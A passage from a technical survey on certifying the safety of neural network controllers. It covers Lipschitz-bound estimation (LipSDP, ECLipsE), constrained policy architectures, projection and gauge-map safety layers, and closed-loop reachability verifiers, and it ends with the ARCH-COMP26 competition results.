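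LipSDP handles one large matrix with rows for every neuron. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, say its computation time grows exponentially with the number of layers, but their timings look closer to cubic. With 40 neurons per layer, going from 10 to 20 layers raised the time from 7.2 to 51 seconds, a factor of seven. Cubic is also the growth rate that ul Abdeen and colleagues give for the semidefinite program in their training method.

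### One layer at a time

ECLipsE splits LipSDP's condition exactly into one condition per layer, so it solves a sequence of small problems instead of one large one. A matrix carries the accumulated information from each layer to the next. Computing time then grows only in proportion to the network's depth. The bound is less precise because ECLipsE fixes each layer's multipliers by looking only one layer ahead.

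A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and calculates it from a formula that does not involve the next layer's weights. In the two-neuron example, it gives a bound of √2, about 1.41. ECLipsE gives 1, the same as LipSDP, because with one hidden layer there is nothing to split.

### Local bounds

A controller only ever receives states from a limited region, and each check in the covering argument concerns a single cell. A bound that holds only there is enough. ECLipsE-Gen-Local calculates such a bound for all inputs within a chosen distance of a centre point. It first runs the network at the centre. At each layer, it multiplies the radius by a Lipschitz bound for the part of the network up to that layer, which shows how far each neuron's input can move from its value at the centre. This range often narrows the possible slopes. For example, a tanh neuron whose input stays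 between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42. (Bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer, can supply such ranges too.)

For inputs within 0.5 of x = 1, both neurons in the example are always on. Their slopes are exactly 1, so the weights cancel and the bound is 0, which is the true value. Around x = 0 the neurons can switch, and the bound stays at 1.

Kuang and colleagues give another example where ranges help and LipSDP does not. Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always zero, but the product of norms gives a bound of a million. LipSDP's bound is no better because it has to allow for both neurons being on at once. For inputs within 0.1 of x = 0.5, the second neuron's input is −500,000 at the centre and changes by at most 100,000, so the neuron stays off and the local bound is 0.

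Small regions give tight bounds, but covering the safe set then takes many of them. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a network with five inputs and five layers of 128 neurons. The product of norms was 67. The slope at the centre was 0.235, and no valid bound can be lower than that. Their local bound was 9.2 for a radius of 1, 1.6 for a radius of 0.2, and 0.235 for a radius of 0.0016. By volume, covering a region one unit wide in each of five variables takes at least about 600 balls of radius 0.2, or 18 trillion of radius 0.0016. If the region is convex, the largest local bound is valid for all of it, because the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

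### Reported bounds and run times

The bounds and times in the table come from Xu and Sivaranjani, who tested randomly generated networks on a laptop. The last column also draws on Wang, Seiler and colleagues, who tested feedback loops with up to 5,000 layers. Network sizes are given as layers × neurons per layer.

| Method | Bound, 20 × 40 | Time | Bound, 70 × 120 | Time | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
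| Product of norms | 5,187 | – | 8 × 10¹⁴ | – | no practical limit |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 3.2 | 51 s | 32,000 (in 10-layer blocks) | 27 min | 25 × 60 undivided; 100 × 50 with a memory-saving version |
| ECLipsE | 10.6 | 23 s | 68,000 | 13 min | 70 × 120 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50.8 | 0.03 s | 31 million | 0.6 s | 5,000 × 50 for later variants |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version | 0.17 | 32 s | 4,800 | 24 min | 70 × 120 |
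| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, fastest version | 42.8 | 0.3 s | 28 million | 3.4 s | 70 × 120 |

The local bounds hold only within a distance of 1 from one chosen point, so they are not directly comparable with the others. For a network of 60 layers with 120 neurons each, the local bound was almost four billion times smaller than LipSDP's, because the network is nearly flat around that point. For a network of 15 layers with 60 neurons each, the local bound was 28 and LipSDP's was 16, even though LipSDP's covers all inputs. The local method chooses its multipliers one layer at a time, as ECLipsE does, and this can loosen the bound more than the local information tightens it.

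The true Lipschitz constants of these networks are unknown, so the table shows only how the methods compare. The digit classifier with bounds of 26.78 and 17.88 suggests that trained networks with few layers leave less room for improvement. On another digit classifier, Xu and Sivaranjani used bounds to certify how much an image can change without changing the network's answer. On average, local bounds certified changes about six times as large as the product of norms did.

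Wang, Seiler and colleagues measured what the small-gain test loses by reducing the network to a single number. In their simulation, one spacecraft docks with another, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a linear controller. They bounded how strongly thrust disturbances can affect the spacecraft's position and velocity. The small-gain test gave bounds between 1.79 and 2.10, depending on how they estimated L. A test that describes every neuron gave 1.15. Their intermediate test gave 1.23, using the same kind of Lipschitz estimate that gave 1.79 in the small-gain test. For this system, keeping more information about the network improved the bound more than tightening the estimate of L did.

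### A quadcopter with too steep a network

In *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter*, Gu and Kumar (2024) needed a Lipschitz bound small enough to prove stability. A conventional controller keeps their simulated quadcopter stable, and a network with five hidden layers of 64 neurons adds corrections to the four motor thrusts. As in Talukder and Kumar's method, a linear matrix inequality determines how large the network's Lipschitz constant may be. With 12 state variables and thrust and torques that may be off by 5%, the limit was 1.2613.

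An older estimate multiplied the layers' norms, measuring vectors by their largest component, and gave a Lipschitz bound of 2,920. Gu and Kumar switched to Euclidean length, proved that their stability condition remains valid, and calculated the bound with LipSDP. They report an improvement of more than 2,400-fold, from 2,920 to 1.2608, but the ratio of those numbers is about 2,300. In addition, 1.2608 is the bound after they scaled down the network. LipSDP's bound for the trained network before scaling was 3.1519. If 2,920 refers to that same network, the new norm and LipSDP together reduced the bound by a factor of about 930.

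Since 3.15 still exceeded the limit, Gu and Kumar multiplied the weights of the last layer by 0.4. They argue that this preserves the network's behaviour because the last layer is linear. But motors respond to the size of a command, and if the network used to add one newton of thrust, it now adds 0.4 newtons. Scaling would preserve a classifier's behaviour, because the highest score is still the highest after all the scores are multiplied by 0.4.

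Scaling down the network can make the plant unstable when the network is the only controller. In the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, the controller u = −0.45x multiplies the deviation by 0.75 at each step. Scaling changes the controller to u = −0.18x and the factor to 1.02, so the deviation grows. This cannot happen to the quadcopter within the region that the proof covers, because the proof holds for every network below the limit, including one that always outputs zero. Gu and Kumar's guarantee therefore still holds after scaling, although the claim about behaviour does not. In their position-tracking test, the quadcopter reached its target faster with the network than without it, but that comparison does not show how much the scaling slowed it down.

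The scaling may have been unnecessary, since 3.15 is only an upper bound and the true constant could already have been below 1.26. But without the better estimate, Gu and Kumar would have had to use the old bound of 2,920 and multiply the last layer by 0.0004 to meet the limit, which would have left the network with almost no effect.

### Building the bound in

An engineer can also enforce the bound during training. Spectral normalisation does this by dividing each weight matrix by its norm. Every layer then has norm 1, so the network's constant is at most 1, and multiplying the output by L allows a constant of up to L. Training programs usually estimate the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector. This estimate approaches the norm from below, so a proof needs a more careful calculation after training.

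Direct parameterisation makes it impossible to violate the bound. The simplest kind uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to construct them, including the Cayley transform. This takes any real square matrix W, forms B = W − Wᵀ, and calculates (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The result is always orthogonal, so ordinary training can adjust W without constraints. For example, if B has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), the result is a rotation by 90 degrees.

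Both techniques rely on the product of norms. If that product is loose, the network's true Lipschitz constant is well below the limit, so the network responds less to input changes than the proof would allow. Other parameterisations, such as the Sandwich layers that Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023, produce only networks that satisfy LipSDP's less restrictive condition.

ul Abdeen and colleagues instead impose LipSDP's condition during training. The difficulty is that weights and multipliers appear multiplied together, which makes the condition non-convex when both can vary. A change of variables makes it convex again, but the computing time still grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For larger networks they split the condition into separate ones for each layer. The best value for each layer is then the square of its norm, so the split version gives up the information that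 made LipSDP tighter than the product.

Kuang and colleagues argue that the product has a poor reputation because networks are trained without regard to it. They replace each ReLU with a pair of activations, cos x and sin x. When x changes slightly, the pair (cos x, sin x) moves by the same distance, so it never goes flat as a ReLU does when it is off. Biases also become unnecessary, because trigonometric identities turn w₁ sin(x + b₁) + w₂ sin(x + b₂) into A cos x + B sin x. If two such neurons cancel, A and B are both zero, and so is the bound. Under the same Lipschitz limits, these networks had lower classification loss than Sandwich layers and other established designs in most tests. Those tests did not involve controllers, so how a built-in bound affects a controller's performance has to be tested separately in simulation.

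### Transformers

Many large robot policies are transformers, networks that divide their input, such as a camera image and an instruction, into pieces called tokens. In a self-attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average over all tokens. A softmax function calculates the weights from scores, each of which is a product of two tokens.

Because of these products, standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant when the inputs are unbounded. In the simplest case, the tokens are the three numbers q, r and −r. Near q = 0, the token q gives all three about equal weight, so its output is close to zero. A small change in q shifts weight between −r and r, and the slope of the output at q = 0 is (2r² + 1)/3. This equals 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100, so no single L bounds the slope for every r. The softmax does not cause this growth, since its own Lipschitz constant is ½, as Luo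 and colleagues show, correcting a value of 1 from earlier papers.

Real inputs are bounded, so suppose every token in this one-dimensional layer lies between −R and R, and we measure distance by the largest change in any token. Changes in the averaged values add at most 1 to the slope. Changes in the scores add at most R² through the token that computes them and at most another R² through the tokens it is compared with. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 + 2R². For R = 10, this bound is 201, and the true constant is at least 67.

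Stacking such layers makes the bound useless. Transformers add each layer's output to its input, which by the sum rule for Lipschitz constants raises the bound from 201 to 202. For 24 layers whose tokens all stay within this range, the product is 202²⁴, or about 10⁵⁵. Transformers usually normalise their tokens, which keeps R from growing, but normalisation divides by the spread of a token's components, so it is very steep where that spread is small.

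The covering argument and the small-gain test therefore cannot yet be used for a large transformer policy, even though its Lipschitz constant L is finite for bounded inputs. One response is to change the architecture. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews transformers designed to be Lipschitz continuous. Another response is to keep the policy unchanged and project its commands onto a safe action set, which requires no bound on L.

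## Simulation experiments with constrained policies

Simulations can measure two things that a safety proof leaves unknown, which are how much a constraint reduces performance and increases computing time, and how close a certified limit is to the point where the system fails. They cannot check the proof's assumptions if the simulator is built on the same ones. When the simulated plant matches the model in the proof and the disturbances stay within the assumed bound, the theorem already implies zero violations, so finding none mainly checks the code.

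### Lipschitz limits on a pendulum and in Pong

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained networks with and without a built-in Lipschitz limit. One task was to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there, using a torque of at most 1 N·m. The state consists of an angle and a speed. A network with its Lipschitz constant limited to L = 4 scored −157, against −153 for an unconstrained one (0 would be perfect). The difference is small, although a Lipschitz limit might be expected to lower the score a lot because the best strategy switches abruptly between positive and negative torque.

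The researchers then delayed the measurements by 0.1 seconds and, in a separate test, let an optimiser alter them by up to 0.11. In the example runs, the limited network held the pendulum upright in both tests, with small oscillations when the measurements were altered, while the unconstrained network failed in both. With L = 4, an alteration of size 0.11 changes the torque by at most 0.44 N·m, less than a quarter of its range, whereas the unconstrained network's torque could swing from one extreme to the other. Across ten networks trained at each limit, robustness fell smoothly as the limit rose. A limit of 3 was too strict and made control worse.

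The other task was the video game Pong, where the network takes images as input and the final score lies between −21 and 21. The last two columns show the average size of the image disturbance needed to make the network lose. The targeted attacks are measured by their Euclidean length.

| Network layers | Lipschitz limit | Steepest slope found | Undisturbed score | Random noise | Targeted attack |
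|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 60 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 58.1 |

Sandwich layers with a Lipschitz limit of 60 tripled the size of the attack needed without reducing reward. Tightening the limit to 10 reduced reward by 0.6 points and raised the attack size needed more than tenfold. Resistance to random noise only about doubled, presumably because noise rarely points in the direction that a network amplifies most.

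The layer type mattered as much as the Lipschitz limit. With spectral normalisation, no network with a limit of 20 or less learned to win. At a limit of 10, the steepest slope the researchers could find was 2.78. Multiplying the layers' norms gives a loose bound, which had made the network much flatter than the limit required. The Cayley network came closer to its limit than the Sandwich network, but it scored lower and was easier to attack. Barbara and colleagues think this is because Sandwich layers can represent a wider range of functions.

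The attack sizes in Pong probably make the policies look more robust than they are. The game is not differentiable, so the attacker maximised the change in the network's output at each frame and did not plan how to win. A better attacker might succeed with smaller attacks. The Lipschitz limits are proven, but they do not guarantee that the pendulum stays up.

### Penalties, imitation and pruning

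Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply Lipschitz limits to harder tasks, often for a different purpose. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses spectral normalization, the layer type that did worst in Pong, for walking robots. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier humanoid studies used Lipschitz constraints mainly to reduce oscillations and typically applied the same limit in every direction.

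*DAMP* (2026), also on humanoid walking, only penalises steepness during training. Its penalty is the average squared slope of the logarithm of the command's probability. If the network draws a single command from a normal distribution with fixed spread, this equals the average squared slope of the mean command, divided by the variance. Penalising the average does not limit the maximum slope. For example, a slope of 1 in 99.99% of states and 100 in the rest gives an average square of about 2, the same as a slope of 1.41 everywhere, but the covering argument would have to use 100.

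*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) applies global Lipschitz limits to networks that imitate an expert. It measures input changes by their largest component, which never exceeds their Euclidean length, so the same limit also covers noise of bounded length. A limit on Euclidean sensitivity gives a much weaker guarantee for changes measured by their largest component, because changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives a vector of length 1. Barbara and colleagues used a Euclidean limit, so their bound guarantees little against attacks that change every pixel slightly, but their Sandwich networks still resisted those attacks. The average attack needed rose from 0.38 per pixel to 2.08 with a Lipschitz limit of 10.

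*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that setting a policy's weights to zero cannot worsen a certain Lipschitz-based certificate. The title overstates this result, because pruning can raise the true Lipschitz constant. In the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), deleting one neuron raises it from 0 to 1. The paper notes that the certificate can be loose, and that a local bound, which follows the true sensitivity more closely, may rise or fall when weights are removed.

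### The price of a projection

Donti and colleagues compared a network with and without projection onto commands that provably stabilise the plant. In both versions, a network adds corrections to the same robust linear controller. The table gives the average cost over 50 runs, first under ordinary conditions and then under a worst-case disturbance. An optimiser chose the worst-case disturbance separately for each controller and revised it every ten steps.

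| Task (state variables) | Network without projection | Linear controller alone | Network with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random system, disturbance bound independent of the command (5) | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Random system, disturbance bound depends on the command (5) | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Pole balanced on a cart (4) | 7.2 / 172.1 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
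| Drone in a vertical plane (6) | 7.7 / 137.6 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Small power grid (3) | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Under ordinary conditions, the projected network beat the linear controller on every task. Its control cost was 57% higher than the unprojected network's on one random system and at most 17% higher on the other tasks. In the worst case it always remained stable, but its control cost on the small power grid was nine times the linear controller's. The theorem guarantees that the state returns to its target but doesn't guarantee a low control cost.

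Computing time depended on the shape of the set of stabilising commands. For the drone this set is a half-space, and projection raised the time for the 50 test runs from 1.19 to 1.30 seconds. For the cart it has a curved boundary, and the time rose from 0.84 to 13.4 seconds. Training took 690 minutes instead of 87. A robust predictive controller, which solves a larger optimisation problem at every step, took 647 seconds for the cart's test runs.

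In the experiments on random systems, the simulator scaled every disturbance to stay within the assumed bound. The theorem already implies stability under that condition, except that it assumes continuous time and the simulator used short time steps. The cart and drone experiments are more informative because the disturbance bound also had to cover the error of approximating nonlinear dynamics with a linear model. Donti and colleagues fitted that bound on a grid with 50 values per variable, and chose the region it had to cover by running a simple controller from 50 starting states. Neither step covered every state, so stability in the experiments is evidence that the fitted bound was good enough, at least for the runs tested.

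The predictive controller was also supposed to be provably robust, but it became unstable on the drone task under the worst-case disturbance, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems. Simulation can reveal this kind of fault, which a proof in exact arithmetic does not cover.

### Corner weights and gauge maps

Tabas and Zhang tested the gauge map on a simulated grid with three generators, three controllable power sources and three fluctuating loads. The six state variables are the generators' angles and frequency deviations, and no angle may deviate by more than 0.1 radians. They also trained a second network with a penalty for violations. It broke the limit early in training, stopped doing so by the end, and then broke it again in testing. The gauge-map network cost less to run than the safe linear controller and never broke the limit. The theorem already guaranteed that it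 wouldn't, because the test used the same linear model and disturbance bound as the proof. The penalised network's failure is the more useful result, since it shows that the network could stay within the limit at the end of training and still break it under new disturbances.

Zheng and colleagues compared corner-weight networks with penalised ones on three tasks. On a pendulum with its angle limited to 1 radian either way, both networks were safe by the end of training, but only the corner-weight network was safe throughout. On a mass attached to a spring, with speed limited to 1, the penalised network still broke the limit after training, while the corner-weight network is reported to have stayed within it.

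That second record cannot follow from a guarantee. The runs start at positions from −2 to 2 and speeds from −1 to 1. At position 2 and speed −1, the spring pulls with a force of 2 but the controller can oppose it with at most 1, so the speed must exceed the limit. Continuing this calculation shows that a violation is unavoidable from about 7% of the starting region. As with the pendulum, the states within the limit do not form a control-invariant set.

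The third task was to fly a hovercraft to a point five metres across and five metres up. The hovercraft stayed within tilt limits of both 0.25 and 0.01 radians, but with the 0.01 limit it failed to reach the target. The tilt limit explains this failure better than the network does. At constant height, a tilt of 0.01 radians gives a sideways acceleration of only 0.1 m/s², so covering five metres and stopping takes at least 14 seconds, compared with about three at 0.25 radians.

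Yang and colleagues compared the constructions on cruise control, which has three state variables, and on collision avoidance between two aircraft, which has six. Each figure is an average over five random starting states and 20 simulated seconds.

| Controller | Cruise: cost | Cruise: solve time | Aircraft: cost | Aircraft: solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive control | 269 | 3.11 s | 1,347 | 44.1 s |
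| Network trained with penalties | 640 (unsafe) | 0.04 s | 712 (unsafe) | 0.06 s |
| The same network, projection added afterwards | 818 | 0.36 s | 2,558 | 1.28 s |
| Network trained with projection | 258 | 0.35 s | 1,901 | 1.30 s |
| Network trained with gauge map | 271 | 0.28 s | 2,158 | 0.74 s |
| Centre of the safe action set, no network | 735 | 0.26 s | 3,496 | 0.69 s |

Training with the projection in place cut the cost by 68% in one task and 26% in the other, compared with adding it after training. The projection picks the nearest safe command without considering later effects, and a network can learn to compensate only if it is trained with the projection in place. This makes training slow, however. In the cruise task, a pass through the training data took 11 seconds with the projection, 8.3 seconds with the gauge map and 0.03 seconds with neither.

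Tabas and Zhang had worried that projection would bias learning towards the boundary of the safe action set. Any such bias seems to have had little effect here, because projection gave slightly lower costs than the gauge map in both tasks, but five starting states are too few to be sure. The gauge map was faster.

A safety constraint cannot lower the best achievable cost, because an unconstrained controller can choose the same commands. The unsafe network's cost of 640 in the cruise task, more than twice that of the networks trained with projection or the gauge map, must therefore reflect poor training. The aircraft results are more plausible, because the unsafe network had a much lower cost than any safe controller.

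The "safe" result in the cruise task also does not simply follow from the theorem, because the brakes are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition in some legal states (at 30 m/s, for gaps between 54 and about 58 metres). Five safe runs are weak evidence that the controller is safe in those states.

### Safe sets made of several pieces

Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a plant with two state variables, a position and a speed, whose safe set is a union of two polytopes. The network had to imitate a given linear controller as closely as safety allowed. An unconstrained network had an average squared error of only 0.000008 but often left the safe set. Retraining that network until a verifier accepted it raised the error to 0.8, compared with 0.3 for ShardNet.

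They also ran it on safe sets with 5,325 to 13,251 pieces that another network had learned. On the two sets that had passed formal verification, none of the 3,000 runs per set left the safe set, as the theorem requires. On an unverified set, where the assumption of control invariance was only roughly true, 20 of 3,000 runs violated the safety constraints. Chung and Kousik suggest that such a set may be usable where a failure rate of about 1% is tolerable. However, their runs lasted only ten steps, and the rate could be higher over a longer drive or flight.

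### How much each kind of proof can certify

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) compares a Lipschitz proof with an invariant-set proof for the same network. The network balances a pole on a cart, and an attacker may falsify the measured angle at every step indefinitely. The Lipschitz proof is a small-gain test. The invariant-set proof starts with an assumed range for the measurements, uses a verifier to bound the network's commands over that range, and calculates where those commands and the attack could take the plant. If the resulting measurements all fall within the assumed range, all later measurements will too.

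The one-variable plant shows why this can succeed when the Lipschitz test fails. Suppose a linear part of the controller cancels the term 1.2x, leaving x⁺ = p(x) + w, where p is the rest of the network and w is at most 0.1 in size. Suppose also that p has slope 2 near zero but never exceeds 0.3 in size. The small-gain test fails because it needs a Lipschitz constant below 1. But from any state between −0.4 and 0.4, the next state is at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 in size, so that interval is invariant. The state may never settle at zero, but it stays bounded, which is enough for safety.

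On the cart, the Lipschitz test passed with measurement errors of up to 0.014 degrees, however far the pole was allowed to lean. When the pole could lean up to 0.7 degrees, the invariant-set test passed with errors 5.3 times as large. Wang, Weng and Daniel also prove that the invariant-set test passes whenever the Lipschitz test does, so the experiment could only show the size of the advantage. It probably understates that advantage, because they estimated the Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can only give too low a value. With a valid upper bound, the Lipschitz test would have passed only with errors of 0.014 degrees or less.

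They measured how tight the certificates were by attacking the same loop. For errors below 0.014 degrees, their attack pushed the pole as far as the certificates allowed, so neither proof was conservative in that range. For larger errors, there was a gap between the safety they could certify and the failures their attack could cause.

The attack also shows that random testing can greatly underestimate the worst case. In a million steps with random errors of up to 0.07 degrees, the pole never moved by more than 0.073 degrees. Errors within the same limit, but timed to excite the loop's resonance, moved it by 0.44 degrees, about 29 standard deviations from the average under random errors.

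Adding exact checks can also enlarge a certified set. To verify their learned safe sets, Chung and Kousik adapted an existing method that treated every inconclusive check as a fault and shrank the set in response. They added an exact check of each suspected fault. The certified set became three times as large, and retraining took 113 rounds instead of 444.

In *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) study how loose Lipschitz constants affect the verification of systems with random disturbances. They want to prove that a controller reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. The certificate is a second network V, which is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state. On average, V falls at each step until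 the system reaches the goal. To reach an unsafe state first, the system would have to raise V to at least 1/(1 − ρ) despite this average decrease, which happens with probability at most 1 − ρ.

A verifier checks the average fall at grid points. At each point, the fall must exceed the grid spacing times

K = L_V × L_f × (L_π + 1),

where the three constants belong to the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. Errors in them multiply. If the bound on L_V is twice too high, and the bound on L_π is 10 instead of 5, K is 3.7 times too large. With four state variables, a uniform grid then needs about 180 times as many points.

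A stronger guarantee also requires a finer grid. Suppose the nearest unsafe state is 0.5 from a starting state. For ρ = 0.9, V must rise from 1 to 10 over that distance, so L_V is at least 18. For ρ = 0.99, V must rise to 100, so L_V is at least 198. If the average fall stays the same, a grid in three variables needs more than 1,000 times as many points for ρ = 0.99 as for ρ = 0.9.

Badings and colleagues tighten the Lipschitz constants by weighting the neurons differently when they measure distance, and they refine the grid only where that could help. With these changes they proved higher probabilities in less time than earlier methods. They also check V at the starting and unsafe states with interval bounds, which are usually tighter than Lipschitz bounds. They still use Lipschitz constants to check that V falls on average.

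## Closed-loop verification on shared benchmarks

A verifier can also enclose the reachable set one control step at a time. It starts with the set of allowed starting states, calculates a set that encloses every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from that set. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, points out that errors compound because each step starts from an enclosure that is already too large.

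This example again uses the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with the controller u = −x and starting states from −1 to 1. The simplest verifier calculates the range of each term separately. The command u lies between −1 and 1, 1.2x between −1.2 and 1.2, and w between −0.1 and 0.1, so the next state lies between −2.3 and 2.3. After a second step, the calculated range is about ±5.2. The true ranges are ±0.3 after one step and ±0.16 after two. The calculation is valid but ignores the link between state and command, so its ranges include cases where the controller pushes in the wrong direction.

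The shape of the enclosures also affects how tightly they fit. Suppose the motion turns a square by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier stores only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Each box is then 1.41 times as wide as the last, and after ten steps the enclosure is 32 times as wide as the true set, which never grew. Many verifiers therefore use zonotopes, which can turn with the motion. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Other verifiers use Taylor models, which describe the state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval.

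Most of these proofs cover a fixed length of time. But if an enclosure lies inside the one just before it, the earlier enclosure is an invariant set, and the proof extends to all future time.

### Bound propagation and splitting

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN encloses the network between two linear functions of the state, which keeps the link between state and command. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how this works for controllers in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. If the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. A neuron that stays on or off over the whole range is linear there and needs no approximation.

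Two ReLU neurons can represent the controller u = −x, since −x = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). Using the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second gives

x⁺ ≤ 1.2x + (1 − x)/2 − αx + 0.1 = (0.7 − α)x + 0.6.

With α = 0, this bound reaches 1.3 at x = 1, and the proof fails. With α = 0.7, it equals 0.6 everywhere. By symmetry, the next state is at least −0.6, so a single calculation proves the safe set is invariant. The verifier looks for good values of α by gradient-based optimisation, which explains the "alpha" in its name.

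For a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and replaces one layer at a time with its linear bounds, until only the input remains. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that working backwards helps because it takes the later layers into account, whereas a forward calculation approximates each layer independently, so the errors accumulate.

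If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the box of states and tries again on each part. In the example, splitting at x = 0 fixes both neurons as on or off, which makes the result exact, ±0.3. A verifier can also split on a neuron instead of a state, treating its on and off cases separately. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the "beta" as multipliers that carry this extra information into the bounds.

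As in the covering proofs, the number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of variables, so it matters which variable the verifier splits. One common rule is to multiply the width of each variable's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and split the variable with the largest product. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

The Lipschitz covering proof needed six checks for this safe set, or three with adapted cells. A single check at x = 0 would show only that the next state lies within 2.3 of zero, which is no better than the bound from calculating the ranges separately. Unlike one global Lipschitz constant, bound propagation uses only the slopes that can occur in the current box and keeps their signs, so it is usually tighter. This advantage can disappear on large boxes, because the linear approximations loosen as the box grows.

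### DeepNNC

One verifier, DeepNNC, does rely on Lipschitz constants. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) present it in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*. DeepNNC treats the closed loop as a black box. It runs the loop from selected starting states up to a chosen time and searches for the smallest and largest value each state variable can have at that time. It doesn't calculate enclosures for the steps in between, so errors from such enclosures cannot build up.

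Suppose the starting states range from 0 to 1, the runs from the two ends finish at 0.3 and 0.5, and the final value has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the starting state. Then the final value cannot be below (0.3 + 0.5)/2 − 1/2 = −0.1, and only a run from 0.4 could reach that minimum. DeepNNC runs the loop from 0.4 next, which divides the interval in two and usually raises the bound. It keeps dividing the interval with the lowest bound until that bound is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value found.

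With several variables, DeepNNC nests its searches, so for each value of the first variable that it tries, it searches over all the others. At 20 values per variable, a problem with six uncertain variables would take 64 million runs.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant. During one control interval of length t, the distance between two runs grows by a factor of at most

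(1 + LᵤLₙt) × e^(Lₓt),

where Lₓ and Lᵤ are the plant's constants with respect to the state and the command, and Lₙ is the network's constant. For Lₓ = Lᵤ = 1, Lₙ = 5 and t = 0.1, the factor is about 1.66 per step, which compounds to about 95 billion over 50 steps. Such a bound is useless for the search. DeepNNC instead takes the steepest slopes between the runs it has already made and multiplies them by a safety factor above 1.

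DeepNNC's soundness theorem holds only if this estimate is high enough. Like the constants estimated for unknown plants, it can be too low, so DeepNNC gives a worst-case guarantee only if someone establishes the constant by other means.

In tests on six benchmarks, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds per problem. On average it was 37 times as fast as Sherlock, 56 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 and 768 times as fast as ReachNN*, three verifiers from around 2020. Its reachable sets had 63% and 77% less area than those of Verisig 2.0 in two cases, and 4% to 10% less in the other four. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, DeepNNC's sets had 1.8 to 2.7 times the area of those found by simulating 1,000 starting states in five cases, and 26 times the area in the sixth, although they call the sets slightly larger. Sampling can miss reachable states, so part of the extra area may be states the system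 can actually reach.

### The 2026 competition

The annual ARCH competition runs verification tools on the same problems and the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks without ranking them. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a version of zonotopes that can have curved sides. CROWN-Reach combines bound propagation for the network with Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. The fourth tool, immrax, also uses bound propagation, but it models a controller that updates its command continuously, while the other three model one that keeps its command fixed between updates.

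The table gives verdicts and times in seconds for seven of the problems. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

| Problem (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.1 |
| Quadrotor (12) | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown, 9.5 | – |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | unknown, 95 | – | unknown, 7.5 | – |
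| Navigation, ordinary training (4) | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | not proved | – |
| Navigation, trained on sets (4) | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 | proved, 33 |
| Single pendulum (2) | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | refuted, 0.03 |
| Airplane (12) | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | refuted, 1.9 | – |

"Unknown" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Its enclosures may have grown too large, or it may have run out of time. The controller may still be safe.

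All four tools proved safety in the cruise control problem, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes while the follower travels at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 metres behind. The follower must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times its speed in m/s, or about 52 metres at the start. The proofs cover only the next five seconds.

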